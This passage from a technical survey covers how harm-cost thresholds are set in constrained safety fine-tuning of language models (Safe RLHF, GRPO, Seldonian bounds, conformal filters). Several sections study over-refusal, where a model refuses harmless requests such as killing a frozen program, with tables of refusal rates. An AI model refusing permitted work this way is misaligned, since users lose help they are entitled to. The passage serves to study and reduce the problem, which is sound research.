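Han's second finding is about the training algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to one prompt and rates each one by its advantage:

advantage = (score of the answer − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

On a harmful prompt, the base reward is 1 − p_h and the penalty is λ·p_h, so an answer's total score is 1 − (1 + λ)·p_h. Suppose two answers have p_h = 0.2 and two have 0.8. At λ = 0, the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3, so the advantages are +1 and −1. At λ = 4, the scores are 0 and −3, with mean −1.5 and standard deviation 1.5, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor 1 + λ, so no value of λ changes the update on that prompt.

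In Han's runs with standard GRPO and mapped scores, the harm multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but harm stayed at 10.2%, no better than the 8.9% without a budget. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch didn't help much either, but skipping the division lowered harm to 6.1% over three runs.

The cancellation is exact only because the reward on harmful prompts was the harm score with its sign reversed. With a separate helpfulness reward, as in Safe RLHF, λ would still affect how the answers to one prompt compare. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) analyses this more general case and shows that dividing the combined score by its standard deviation is the same as standardizing reward and cost separately and then changing their weights. A cost weight of λ becomes λ × (standard deviation of the cost) / (standard deviation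 of the combined score). If reward and cost both have a weight of 0.5, but the reward's standard deviation within a group is five times the cost's and the two are uncorrelated, the effective weights are about 0.98 for reward and 0.20 for cost. These weights also change from prompt to prompt.

Their fix is to standardize the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers. In a simulated grid where an agent had to limit two kinds of mishap to 1% each, the standard method drove both rates to nearly zero even with small multipliers, leaving the allowance unused. With separate standardization, the rates rose towards the limit. On school mathematics problems, with correctness as the constraint and shorter answers as the goal, a 7-billion-parameter model got 88.7% right with the fix and 73.1% without it. Han's figures of 8.9%, 7.6% and 4.8% come from this version, which did better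 than skipping the division (4.8% against 6.1%) but moved the model about twice as far from its reference.

Girgis and colleagues also avoid the calibration problem, because each of their costs is 1 if a violation occurred and 0 if not, so the average cost is the violation rate. This works when a simulator or a program can detect violations, but no such detector exists for harm in text.

### Does the cost model react to words?

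*Certifiable Safe RLHF* claims that Safe RLHF's cost model responds to sensitive words instead of meaning. The main evidence comes from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which the harmless ones contain alarming words. The researchers had the Safe RLHF language model answer all 450, then checked whether each cost model recognised proper answers to the harmless prompts and proper refusals of the harmful ones.

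| Who judged the answers | Proper answers to benign prompts | Proper refusals of harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's cost model | 18 of 250 | 14 of 200 |
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF*'s cost model | 225 of 250 | 187 of 200 |
| Human reviewers | 221 of 250 | 179 of 200 |

The researchers were promoting their own cost model, and they deliberately included harmless answers with sensitive words in their training data. Even so, the gap is very large, and if the cost model behaves the same way in training, a threshold on its average score is badly wrong.

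I doubt that keywords are the main cause, though.

The XSTest result has no comparison group of benign prompts without alarming words. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports a broader test on 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own test data, in which the cost model flagged all 534 unsafe answers but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. A model that flags nearly everything as harmful would fail XSTest the same way, whatever words the answers contained.

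An error in the overall level of the scores would explain this at least as well. The paper lists four answers to sensitive questions with their Safe RLHF scores. The three that people judged safe scored 0.68, 0.70 and 0.80, and the one they judged unsafe scored 0.84, so a cut-off of 0.82 would sort all four correctly. Four hand-picked examples prove little, but they fit an error in level better than an inability to tell safe from unsafe.

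The numbers also differ from other measurements. Dai and colleagues reported about 86% accuracy for their unified cost model, while the 1,000-example test implies 58%. Peng and colleagues found that 91% of the released Safe RLHF model's answers had a cost of 0 or less, while in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* the cost model passed only 94 of the 1,000 answers it scored from a Safe RLHF model. Different prompts, cost models or cut-offs could explain this, but someone would have to rerun the test to find out.

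The paper gives a mathematical reason for the level to drift upwards. Suppose one safe answer has a cost of −0.9, and annotators always rank a second safe answer as slightly more harmful. The ranking term pushes the second answer's cost up, and its safety label pushes it down. The paper assumes that the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of labels, since five answers make ten pairs but have only five labels. Under this assumption, it calculates that the second answer's cost ends up at about +0.1, on the harmful side.

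This depends on counting each label once. Safe RLHF's loss, as the same paper writes it, includes both answers' labels in every pair, so an answer's label counts as often as its comparisons do. The two pushes then balance at a cost of −0.45, halfway between the safer answer's cost and 0, and the answer stays on the safe side. The general worry that rankings can disturb the zero is reasonable, but this example doesn't show that they do.

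Whatever the cause, replacing Safe RLHF's cost model with the researchers' own, while keeping the adjustable λ, raised the share of answers that people judged safe from 64.0% to 75.3%. Changing only the penalty gave 70.3%, and changing both gave 93.6%. On JailbreakBench, a public set of adversarial prompts, the figures were 57.0% with neither change, 71.0% with only the new cost model, 67.5% with only the new penalty, and 91.5% with both.

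### How training moves answers away from the labels

A scorer calibrated on one set of answers can become miscalibrated as constrained training changes the answers. Suppose a scorer gives 0.05 both to dull answers, which are harmful 1% of the time, and to detailed, helpful answers, which are harmful 30% of the time. If 86% of answers are dull and 14% detailed at first, about 5% are harmful and the score is right on average. Both kinds have the same cost score, but the detailed kind has a higher reward, so training favours it. If its share grows to 60%, the true harm rate rises to 18% while the average score stays at 0.05. This can happen without the optimizer having any information about the scorer's errors, because it favours high reward at a given cost score, and answers with underestimated costs often provide that.

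Evidence from several settings shows that a score's bias depends on which model wrote the answers. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partly finished solution will succeed, consistently overestimated success, and more so for weaker language models, because the scores don't account for which model is solving the problem. Recalibration brought the average error close to zero. In Han's runs, the refusal bias stayed between 0.14 and 0.18, but the harm bias moved as the model changed. Han therefore fitted the map to answers from a whole training run without a budget, not just to answers from the starting model.

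New kinds of prompts can do just as much damage. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) set cut-offs on calibrated scores so that 5% of harmless examples would be falsely flagged. The rate was 5.1% to 6.0% on test data from the same benchmark and 17.4% to 19.5% on a different benchmark. *UniGuard* (2026) tuned a confidence cut-off so that a guard would decide at least 80% of cases by itself and pass on the rest. On three unfamiliar benchmarks, the guard decided only 34% to 42% unless its training included an extra calibration term.

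Safe RLHF partly handles this by collecting new labels and training a new cost model in each round. This limits how far the answers can move before someone checks them, but they can still move a long way within a single round. A developer can also label a fresh sample during training and compare the harmful share with the scorer's average, much as Li and colleagues do to adjust their dead zone. With 200 labels and a true rate of 10%, the estimate is typically off by about 2 percentage points, which is accurate enough to catch a bias like the one in Han's refusal scores.

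Calibration is harder for budgets well below 1%. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), which used Jev to extract facts from police crash reports, notes that Jev returns probabilities only on a fixed grid. If the smallest value above zero were 0.01 and the true rate were 0.1%, a calibrated scorer would have to return exactly 0 for at least 90% of cases. Otherwise its average would be too high, even if it ranked the cases perfectly. Using labels instead is also difficult at that level, because estimating a rate of 0.1% to within a few hundredths of a percentage point takes about 10,000 labels.

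## How published systems have picked the threshold

The table lists thresholds from published experiments, all written as upper limits on cost, so a lower number is stricter.

| System | Cost model | Threshold | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, round 1 | Rankings and safety labels | 0 | Boundary learned from the labels |
| Dai and colleagues, rounds 2 and 3 | Retrained each round, with a penalty on large scores | −3 | No reason given in the 2023 paper |
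| Liu and colleagues | Rankings and safety labels | 0 | Learned boundary |
| Chittepu and colleagues (2025), high-confidence method | Rankings only | 0 | Safe RLHF's first-round value |
| Chittepu and colleagues (2026), inference-time method, Llama | Rankings only | −4 | Starting model already had a low average cost |
| The same, Qwen | Rankings only | 0.8 | Starting model needed a looser limit |
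| Chittepu and colleagues (2026), Safe RLHF run compared with RAD | Rankings only | −10 | 10 points below the reference model |
| *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* | Released by the Peking University group | 1.4 to 1.6 | Four values tried |
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | Classifier scoring from 0 to 1 | 0.5 for a single answer | Lower scores count as safe |
| Han | Probability of harm | 0.10 | Target rate of 10% |

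Han's 0.10 is the easiest entry to interpret because it is a target for the share of harmful answers. The 0.5 in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* is also on a probability scale, but it separates safe from unsafe answers and isn't a target for the average. Every other entry is a value on the scale of a particular cost model.

### Why the numbers don't transfer

Two experiments on Llama-3.2-3B show that a threshold value means little on its own. In the 2026 paper, choosing the best of 20 answers to each prompt could not bring the average cost down to −5. In the 2025 paper, Chittepu and colleagues trained the same model to meet a limit of −12. Training can reach lower average costs than selection can, but the two cost models may also have different zero points.

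The average cost also depends on the prompts. Suppose a model's answers cost −5 on ordinary prompts and +5 on red-teaming prompts. The same model's average is −3 with 20% red-teaming prompts and −1 with 40%. Dai and colleagues changed the mix of prompts at the start of each round, so meeting a limit of −3 could have required different behavior in rounds two and three even if they had kept the same cost model.

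Dai and colleagues used the learned zero as their limit only in the first round of Safe RLHF, although Chittepu and colleagues describe 0 as the method's tolerance for harm. The most likely reason for the move to −3 is that each round started from the model the previous round had produced. By round two, that model's average cost was probably already below 0, so a limit of 0 might have had no effect. Checking this would require the model's average cost under the new cost model, which the 2023 paper doesn't report.

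By the earlier rough estimate, a clearly harmless answer should score about −3.4 on the later cost models. If harmful answers scored +3.4, a limit of −3 would allow about 6% of answers to be harmful. Real scores vary more than this, but the estimate suggests that −3 was a demanding limit. On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of the round-three model's answers harmful, compared with 53.08% for Alpaca-7B. This drop doesn't show that −3 was the right limit, because new prompts, new cost models and more training also contributed.

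### Taking the learned zero

The simplest choice is τ = 0, with a cost model trained on safety labels as well as rankings. This requires labels on individual answers and enough prompts with both harmful and harmless answers. Unlike other thresholds, 0 doesn't need to change when every score is rescaled.

The labelling rule determines how strict the boundary is. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* labelled an answer unsafe if it contained information that could help someone cause harm, whatever the user intended. A working explanation of lock picking would therefore count as unsafe even if the user were writing a novel. Annotators who considered the user's purpose might label the same answer safe. Two cost models can therefore both put their boundary exactly where their labels imply and still classify the same answer differently.

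A limit of 0 on the average cost can still let many harmful answers through. A developer who uses the cost model's learned zero as the limit should therefore sample the trained model's answers and check whether people label about half of those scoring near 0 as harmful, and whether the overall share of harmful answers is acceptable. If only the first check passes, the cost model is fine but the limit needs to be lower.

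### Measuring from the starting model

Chittepu and colleagues (2026) set different cost limits for two models because the models had different average costs after fine-tuning on example answers. The Llama model's average cost was already low, so they considered a strict limit of −4 appropriate. The Qwen model needed a more permissive limit, which they set at 0.8. They used the same limits when they trained Safe RLHF models for comparison.

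The description doesn't include a formula for getting from a starting average to a limit, so another team couldn't use it to derive −4 or 0.8. Qwen's limit of 0.8 also looks looser than it was. Its multiplier λ came out at 2.0, compared with about 0.6 for Llama at −4. If the two models used the same reward and cost models, Qwen's limit put over three times as much weight on cost.

A developer could make the rule explicit:

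τ = (average cost of the reference model) − m

Here m is the required improvement. How strict a fixed m of 2 points is would depend on the cost model's scale, but a developer could instead set m to a fraction of the standard deviation of the reference model's costs. Suppose those costs average −1 with a standard deviation of 4, and m is half the standard deviation. The limit is then −3. If a second cost model doubles every score, the average becomes −2, the standard deviation 8 and the limit −6, which is the same requirement in new units.

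This method needs only prompts, sampled answers and a cost model, with no new safety labels. Its main weakness is that a more harmful starting model gets a looser limit. For example, a starting model with an average cost of +6 and the same standard deviation of 4 would get a limit of +4. Setting the limit relative to a model that people have already judged acceptable would avoid this, as long as both models answer the same prompts so that the cost model's offsets cancel.

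### Adding a margin for sampling error

A model's true average cost can be above τ even when its average on a sample is below τ. The high-confidence method of Chittepu and colleagues (2025) accounts for this uncertainty with the Seldonian framework, a general approach to machine learning in which the user specifies an undesirable outcome and a maximum probability δ of getting it. Here the undesirable outcome is returning a model whose true average cost exceeds τ, and δ is 0.1.

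The method has four steps:

1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a held-out safety set.
2. Train the language model so that its average cost, plus K times the standard deviation of its costs, is at most τ.
3. Sample answers to the held-out prompts and calculate an upper bound on the average cost.
4. Return the model if the bound is at most τ. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

For m held-out answers with average cost c̄ and standard deviation s, the upper bound is

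U = c̄ + t·s/√m

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for δ = 0.1 and a large sample. With 4,000 answers and a standard deviation of 10, the margin t·s/√m is about 0.2. At τ = 0, a model with a sample average of −0.3 passes and one with an average of −0.1 fails, although both appear to meet the limit.

The t-test assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable with thousands of answers. Chittepu and colleagues also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only a known range for the scores. If the scores lie between −20 and 20, the margin for 4,000 answers is about 0.68. The Hoeffding version makes a weaker assumption than the t-test but rejects more models.

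The printed algorithm compares the bound with 0 and never subtracts τ from the costs. This makes no difference at τ = 0, but at τ = −4 it would let a model with an average cost of −1 pass. Anyone implementing a nonzero limit should compare the bound with τ.

The training margin is much larger than the test margin. Chittepu and colleagues set

K = 4·t/√B + 2·t/√n

where B is the number of answers in a training batch and n is the size of the safety set. The first part allows for noise in small batches. The second allows for the many comparisons that training makes on the same data, which can make a model look safer than it is. With B = 128 and n = 4,000, K is about 0.5. If the standard deviation of the costs is 10, training must then reach an average of about −5 to satisfy a nominal limit of 0.

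The multipliers 4 and 2 came from experiments, where they balanced safety and helpfulness well. So the threshold still has a hand-tuned part, which is now in K, while the final test provides the statistical guarantee.

Penalising the standard deviation also changes which answers training discourages. The extra term penalises costs that are far from the average in either direction. Suppose the average is −5, the standard deviation is 10 and K is 0.5. Raising the cost of an answer at +5 by one point counts as 1.5 points, while lowering the cost of an answer at −15 by one point counts as only 0.5. This weakens the incentive to offset harmful answers by making harmless ones even more harmless.

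Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. For each of the two larger models, GPT-4o-mini compared the method's answers to 100 prompts with those of a Safe RLHF model. For Qwen2.5-3B, it judged the new method's answers less harmful in 49% of cases and more harmful in 33%, and more helpful in 57% and less helpful in 29%. The helpfulness figures for Llama-3.2-3B were 55% and 30%. Chittepu and colleagues report the same trend for Qwen2-1.5B but give no figures.

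The gain in helpfulness is surprising because every model that satisfies the pessimistic limit also satisfies the ordinary one, so the best model under the ordinary limit should do at least as well on the training objective. The Safe RLHF runs must have fallen short of the best result possible under their limit, or GPT-4o-mini's judgments must differ from the reward model's. The new method also used a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than the original Safe RLHF's PPO, which may have helped. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the pessimistic limit.

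To test the guarantee, they ran the method 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with 1,000 training examples and τ = 0. All 30 models passed the safety test and met the limit on a large held-out dataset. The true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, just within the promised 10%. In a separate test with one run per limit, the method met limits as low as −12, while Safe RLHF exceeded its limit at −9 and −12. Safe RLHF aims for an average exactly at the limit, so small errors can easily push it over.

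The safety test requires several thousand held-out prompts but no labels, because the cost model scores the answers. So the test can't detect errors in the cost model. The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the safety set, and Chittepu and colleagues note that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection.

Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. If a developer responds to "No Solution Found" by training and testing again, each new test is another chance for an unsafe model to pass. If five models each have an average cost just above the limit and are tested on fresh prompts, the chance that at least one passes approaches 41%. The developer would have to use a smaller δ for each test to keep the overall risk at 10%.

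### Reading a cutoff from precision and recall

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta used a safety threshold in training its chat models. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Safety scores ranged from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning safer answers. The safety score determined the reward if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to provoke an unsafe answer or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, the helpfulness score determined the reward.

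"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" uses a threshold of 0.15, chosen by performance on Meta's safety test set. At that cutoff, 89% of the answers flagged were unsafe (precision), and 55% of the unsafe answers were flagged (recall). Favouring precision makes sense for a rule that overrides helpfulness on ordinary prompts. The 45% of unsafe answers it missed mattered less on prompts tagged as safety-related, where the safety score applied anyway.

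This cutoff applies to each answer separately, so harmless answers can't offset harmful ones, and it doesn't use λ. The method needs a test set with reliable labels, and the result depends on the share of unsafe answers in that set. Suppose the set had 1,000 unsafe answers and 1,000 safe ones. The cutoff would catch 550 unsafe answers and wrongly flag about 68 safe ones, a precision of 89%. If only 1% of 10,000 answers in use were unsafe and the scorer's error rates stayed the same, the cutoff would catch 55 unsafe answers and wrongly flag about 670 safe ones, and precision would fall to under 8%.

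Recall and the share of safe answers that the cutoff wrongly flags don't depend on the number of unsafe answers in this way, so they are better figures to carry over from a test set. Both can still change when training or new prompts change the answers.

### Finding where the score stops tracking quality

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, study rewards made of several learned component scores. They set each component's threshold at its proxy point, the value beyond which a higher score no longer means better answers, and train with Lagrange multipliers that keep the component from exceeding it.

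To find a proxy point, a developer trains models to different values of the score and plots a trusted evaluation against it. Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlation between component scores shifts their proxy points, so a point found for one score alone may not hold when several are combined.

For a cost model, the equivalent is the average cost below which further reductions no longer make answers less harmful. This sets the lower end of the sensible range for τ, but it doesn't determine how much harm is acceptable within that range.

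In Chittepu and colleagues' (2026) results, the apparent safety gain from weighting cost depends heavily on which evaluation is trusted. They chose among 20 Llama answers to each of 1,024 prompts, using a cost weight of 0, about 0.6 (the calibrated value) or 2.0. The Peking University group's unified cost model rated the answers chosen with the calibrated weight as much less harmful than those chosen with no weight, but GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings barely changed.

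GPT-4o-mini's ratings would put the proxy point close to where the model started, which Chittepu and colleagues attribute to a problem with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73 across methods and weights, compared with 0.13 for the Peking University models' scores, so it seemed to be rating general quality both times. The researchers recommend the Peking University models for checking whether a model meets its limit.

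Their explanation is plausible, but those models come from the group that also produced the preference data behind the cost model. The two cost models may share mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with people would be. Human ratings of a few hundred answers at each weight would have settled the question. Those ratings and the extra training runs are the main expenses of this method, and a developer would have to repeat both for a new cost model or starting model.

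### Choosing a cutoff for a target rate

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and filter its answers. The filter compares each answer's scores with cutoffs and changes the output if a score is too high. *MultiRisk* (2025) gives a method for choosing these cutoffs when the filter must meet several limits in a set order of priority.

The basic idea is easiest to see with one limit. The developer collects n labelled answers and picks the loosest cutoff for which

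(harmful answers that pass + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target rate

With 199 labelled answers and a target of 5%, at most 9 harmful answers may pass, because (9 + 1)/200 is 5%. The extra 1 allows for the next, unlabelled answer. If that answer comes from the same source as the labelled ones, the chance that it is harmful and passes is at most 5%, averaged over possible labelled samples.

*MultiRisk* extends this guarantee to several limits. In a test with three constraints on the Peking University group's safety data, using scores from a language model judge and a perplexity filter (which measures how unlikely text is), each rate was close to its target. The scores don't need to be calibrated, because the labelled data show what rate each cutoff produces. But with a poor scorer, the filter needs a stricter cutoff to reach the target, so it blocks more harmless answers.

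The guarantee holds only while the labelled sample resembles the answers being filtered. A developer therefore can't choose a cutoff once and then train against the same score, because training changes the answers. A filter on a finished model avoids this problem, but users who learn what it blocks can still change their prompts, and the developer would then need new labels.

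## What changes as the threshold moves, from permissiveness to over-refusal

A loose cost threshold lets harmful answers through, while a strict one can cause over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests. The threshold acts through the multiplier λ, which sets the weight of the cost penalty. Training uses one λ for every prompt, so when answers to a few dangerous questions raise it, the penalty also grows on answers to harmless questions, such as those about computer games.

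### How the penalty reaches harmless prompts

Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen program. The reference model is equally likely to give a helpful answer, with reward 2 and cost −2, or a refusal, with reward 0 and cost −4. Neither is harmful, but the cost model rates the refusal as safer. With β = 1, the formula for the best model at a given λ gives e^(2λ−2) refusals for every helpful answer. The next table uses the values of λ from the earlier three-answer example.

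| Limit τ in the three-answer example | λ | Refusals of the harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39 or higher | 0 | 12% |
| 0 | 0.20 | 17% |
| −1 | 0.33 | 21% |
| −3 | 0.70 | 35% |
| −3.9 | 1.46 | 72% |

The model never gave a harmful answer to this request. Refusals increase only because other prompts raised λ.

The change is gradual here because β = 1 keeps the model close to its starting point. With β = 0.1, refusals rise from 0.2% at λ = 0.7 to 12% at λ = 0.9 and 88% at λ = 1.1. The refusal overtakes the helpful answer when λ equals the reward gap divided by the cost gap, which is 2/2 = 1. Near that point, slightly tightening the threshold can move the model from nearly always answering a type of request to nearly always refusing it.

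All of this assumes that the cost model scores a refusal below a harmless answer. That gap can come from the harmlessness rankings, because annotators had to rank every pair, even when both answers were harmless. It doesn't come from the safety labels, which are −1 for both answers. The gap is probably small for a soup recipe and larger for a request that sounds dangerous, where the cost model is less confident that the helpful answer is harmless. If the gap were 0.2 instead of 2, the refusal rate at λ = 0.70 would be 13%, barely more than at λ = 0.

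The evidence on real cost models is indirect, and some of it goes against the assumption. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives an example in which a user wants sensitive information from government databases and gets a short refusal that calls social engineering dangerous and unethical. Safe RLHF's cost model gave this refusal a cost of 0.70, on the harmful side of 0. If refusals cost 0.7 and helpful answers −2, raising λ to 0.70 would reduce refusals of the harmless request to 2%. But if the cost model scores everything too high, the gap between refusals and helpful answers may be unchanged. To settle this, we would need the model's scores for a refusal and a helpful answer to the same harmless prompt.

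An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that the gap is modest. They trained one model on harmlessness rankings alone, which resembles using an extremely large λ. The model fully or partly refused only 4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which are written to sound harmful. If annotators had consistently ranked refusals as safer than harmless answers, that figure should have been much higher. However, the training data is mostly risky questions, so it may contain few pairs that contrast a refusal with a full answer to a harmless question.

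Over-refusal can also develop when harmless answers aren't penalized. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training it to refuse questions about killing people can change how it answers questions about killing programs. RePO's rectified cost, which counts both answers to the harmless request as 0, would remove the direct pressure to refuse but not this effect of shared weights.

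### How the mix of prompts changes the result

The same threshold can produce different refusal rates depending on how many training prompts are "risky", meaning that they invite harmful answers. Suppose every risky prompt behaves like the three-answer example and every other prompt behaves like the request about the frozen program. β is again 1, and the limit applies to the average cost over all prompts.

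| Limit τ | Share of risky prompts | λ | Refusals of harmless prompts | Harmful answers to risky prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 12% | 67% |
| 0 | 80% | 0.12 | 15% | 52% |
| −2 | 20% | 0.26 | 19% | 34% |
| −2 | 80% | 0.45 | 25% | 15% |
| −3 | 20% | 0.89 | 44% | 1% |
| −3 | 80% | 0.72 | 36% | 3% |

With a limit of 0 and few risky prompts, the low costs of harmless answers offset the costs of harmful ones, so the limit is slack and the model gives the harmful answer to two thirds of risky prompts. At limits of 0 and −2, a larger share of risky prompts raises λ, so the model gives fewer harmful answers and refuses more harmless requests.

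At a limit of −3 the effect is reversed. A helpful answer to a harmless prompt costs −2, which is above the limit, so the model can meet the limit on those prompts only by refusing them. When they make up 80% of the training set, most of the cost reduction has to come from them, and refusals reach 44%. In this example the reversal happens at a limit of about −2.6, where both kinds of prompt have the same average cost.

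A developer can check for this before training by scoring good answers to ordinary requests with the cost model. If their average cost is above the intended limit, the limit directly penalises helpfulness. Safe RLHF's limit of −3 may have been close to this point, since the earlier rough estimate puts clearly harmless answers at around −3.4 on Safe RLHF's later cost models.

Han averages harm over only the harmful training prompts and refusals over only the benign ones, so adding benign prompts can't dilute the average harm and loosen the harm budget. Benign prompts also carry no harm penalty. The scorer rates only the response, because a reward that rated the prompt's harmfulness would push the model towards refusing everything. This method requires the developer to know in advance which training prompts are harmful.

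### Three rounds and seven fixed weights

The share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45% over Safe RLHF's three rounds, but Dai and colleagues changed much more than the threshold.

Helpfulness seems to have risen at the same time. Dai and colleagues compared models using Elo scores, where the gap between two models' scores gives the chance that one is preferred over the other. On helpfulness, the third-round model scored 364 points higher than the starting model with human judges and 245 points higher with GPT-4 as judge. These gaps correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. On harmlessness, it gained 238 points with human judges and 268 with GPT-4.

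These figures are weak evidence about over-refusal, because the evaluation prompts came from the 14 harm categories, open-source datasets and red-teaming. Helpfulness scores also depend heavily on the instructions given to the judges. Kim and colleagues found that human annotators rated the Safe RLHF model much less helpful than its starting model, and they attribute the difference from other evaluations to how each one defined helpfulness. They also suspect that GPT-4 favours safer answers when asked about helpfulness, which would hide refusals.

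One of Dai and colleagues' examples shows how hard over-refusal is to define. A red-teaming prompt asked the model to explain the advantages of restricting access to education. The second-round model listed some, such as less crowded classrooms, and the researchers counted this as a successful attack. The third-round model refused because the idea goes against equitable education. A student preparing for a debate could reasonably ask the same question and would call the refusal a failure.

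Dai and colleagues didn't vary the threshold within a round, but they compared the first round of Safe RLHF with what they call reward shaping, which keeps the weight on cost fixed. They trained models with seven weights (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100), and GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the starting model's. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

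In theory, a fixed weight equal to the λ that the threshold implies should give the same model as the threshold. Safe RLHF's advantage must therefore come from something the theory leaves out, such as λ changing during training, or from the seven tested weights missing a good one between them. The experiment supports adjusting λ in this setup, but it used only one threshold, so it doesn't show what a stricter or looser one would have done.

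SACPO, the method in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), trains a model for helpfulness first and then for safety, with a fixed safety weight λ. The paper proves that the ideal result is the same as training for both at once. λ is fixed because measurements of a language model during training were too noisy to adjust it reliably. The practical version, P-SACPO, deliberately sets λ above the estimated right value, then looks for a compromise between the resulting overcautious model and the one trained for reward alone. The drawback, according to the paper's theory, is that the bound on lost performance grows exponentially with the error in λ.

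### Harm budgets of 20%, 10% and 5%

Han's experiment comes closest to moving the threshold while holding everything else fixed. The runs below used the commercial scorer Jev without recalibration and kept the refusal budget at 0.10. Harm is the share of harmful answers to about 1,025 held-out adversarial prompts. Refusals are counted out of 100 queries from MOSSBench, a set of image-and-text requests that look risky but are benign.

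| Harm budget or weight | Final λ for harm | Held-out harm | Change from no budget, in points (95% interval) | Refusals out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No budget | 0 | 12.2% | | 4 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 12.0% | −0.2 (−1.6 to +1.2) | 2 |
| 0.10 | 1.42 | 7.6% | −4.6 (−6.2 to −3.0) | 3 |
| 0.05 | 3.78 | 6.5% | −5.7 (−7.3 to −4.1) | 3 |
| Fixed weight of 2 | 2 | 8.1% | −4.1 (−5.9 to −2.4) | 5 |
| Fixed weight of 1.42 | 1.42 | 12.0% | −0.2 (−1.7 to +1.3) | 4 |

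With the loosest budget, λ peaked at 0.98, returned to 0 by step 53 and stayed there, so the run ended up much like the one with no budget. With the tightest budget, λ was still rising when training stopped at step 80, and the scorer's estimate of harm on the training prompts was 0.09, above the 0.05 target.

Each row comes from one training run, which Han calls seed 0. The intervals describe uncertainty about the test prompts and leave out variation between training runs, which was large. Han repeated only the 0.10 budget, with three seeds in total:

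| Seed | Harm with no budget | Harm with a budget of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.2% | 7.6% |
| Second | 10.8% | 5.1% |
| Third | 10.0% | 9.8% |

The average fall was 3.5 points (95% interval 2.5 to 4.6), but the third model hardly improved. Models with the same budget differed by up to 4.7 points, while the 0.10 and 0.05 budgets differed by only 1.1. The evidence that a budget of 0.10 reduces harm more than 0.20 is therefore much stronger than the evidence that 0.05 reduces it more than 0.10. The three budgets ranked in the same order on all four test benchmarks and with a second, stricter judge, but those checks used the same three models.

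Han traces the variation to the start of training. In runs where the scorer measured more harm early on, λ rose further and the final model was safer. The average λ was 1.33 in the run that improved by 0.2 points and 2.36 in the run that improved by 5.7. The same budget can therefore result in quite different amounts of pressure within 80 steps.

The multiplier λ is hard to reuse as a fixed weight. A weight of 2, the peak value of λ under the 0.10 budget, matched that budget's result, but a weight of 1.42, where λ settled, left harm at 12.0%. The weight of 2 didn't transfer to Han's open scorer, where it gave 9.7% harm, compared with 7.1% for a calibrated budget.

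The models refused between 2 and 4 of 100 benign queries under every budget, and Han concludes that the reduction in harm did not come with more of these refusals. A sample of 100 queries is too small to distinguish 2 refusals from 4. If a model refuses 3 of 100, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 8%.

On the adversarial prompts, refusals rose from 40.9% to 51.3% under the 0.10 budget and to 53.9% under the 0.05 budget. The move to the 0.10 budget added about 10 points of refusals but removed fewer than 5 points of harm, so on balance more than half of the extra refusals replaced answers that the judge had already counted as safe. Refusing an adversarial request is usually acceptable, but a safe answer, such as a warning or a legitimate alternative, may serve the user better.

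When Han used a safety prompt to instruct the untrained model to decline harmful requests, harm fell from 17.1% to 5.0%, but refusals of the 100 benign queries rose from 3% to 25%. The calibrated budgets reached a similar harm rate, 4.8%, with only 4% refusals, averaged over three seeds. This is probably because Han's training also rewarded useful answers to 200 benign queries that looked risky, while the prompt provided no similar incentive.

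### Refusals on XSTest

Kim and colleagues tested several methods on XSTest, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. They counted both full and partial refusals of the 250 harmless prompts.

| Method | Refusals of harmless prompts | Harmful answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness rankings | 0% | 85.5% |
| DPO, only pairs with a safe preferred answer | 0.4% | 73.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness rankings | 4.0% | 18.5% |
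| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 15.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 14.0% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 15.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 0% |

Moving from DPO on helpfulness rankings to Safe RLHF removed 140 harmful answers and added 8 refusals, about one for every 17 harmful answers removed. Moving from Safe RLHF to SafeDPO added about three refusals for every four harmful answers removed. The methods differ in more than strictness, so this isn't a true threshold sweep. Still, the pattern matches the calculations of λ, in which each further reduction in cost near the floor gives up much more reward than the one before.

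Safe RLHF, SACPO and P-SACPO refused 8, 6 and 3 of the 250 harmless prompts, respectively, and these differences are too small to rank them. The training setups also differed, because Kim and colleagues trained the Safe RLHF model themselves but used released models for the other two.

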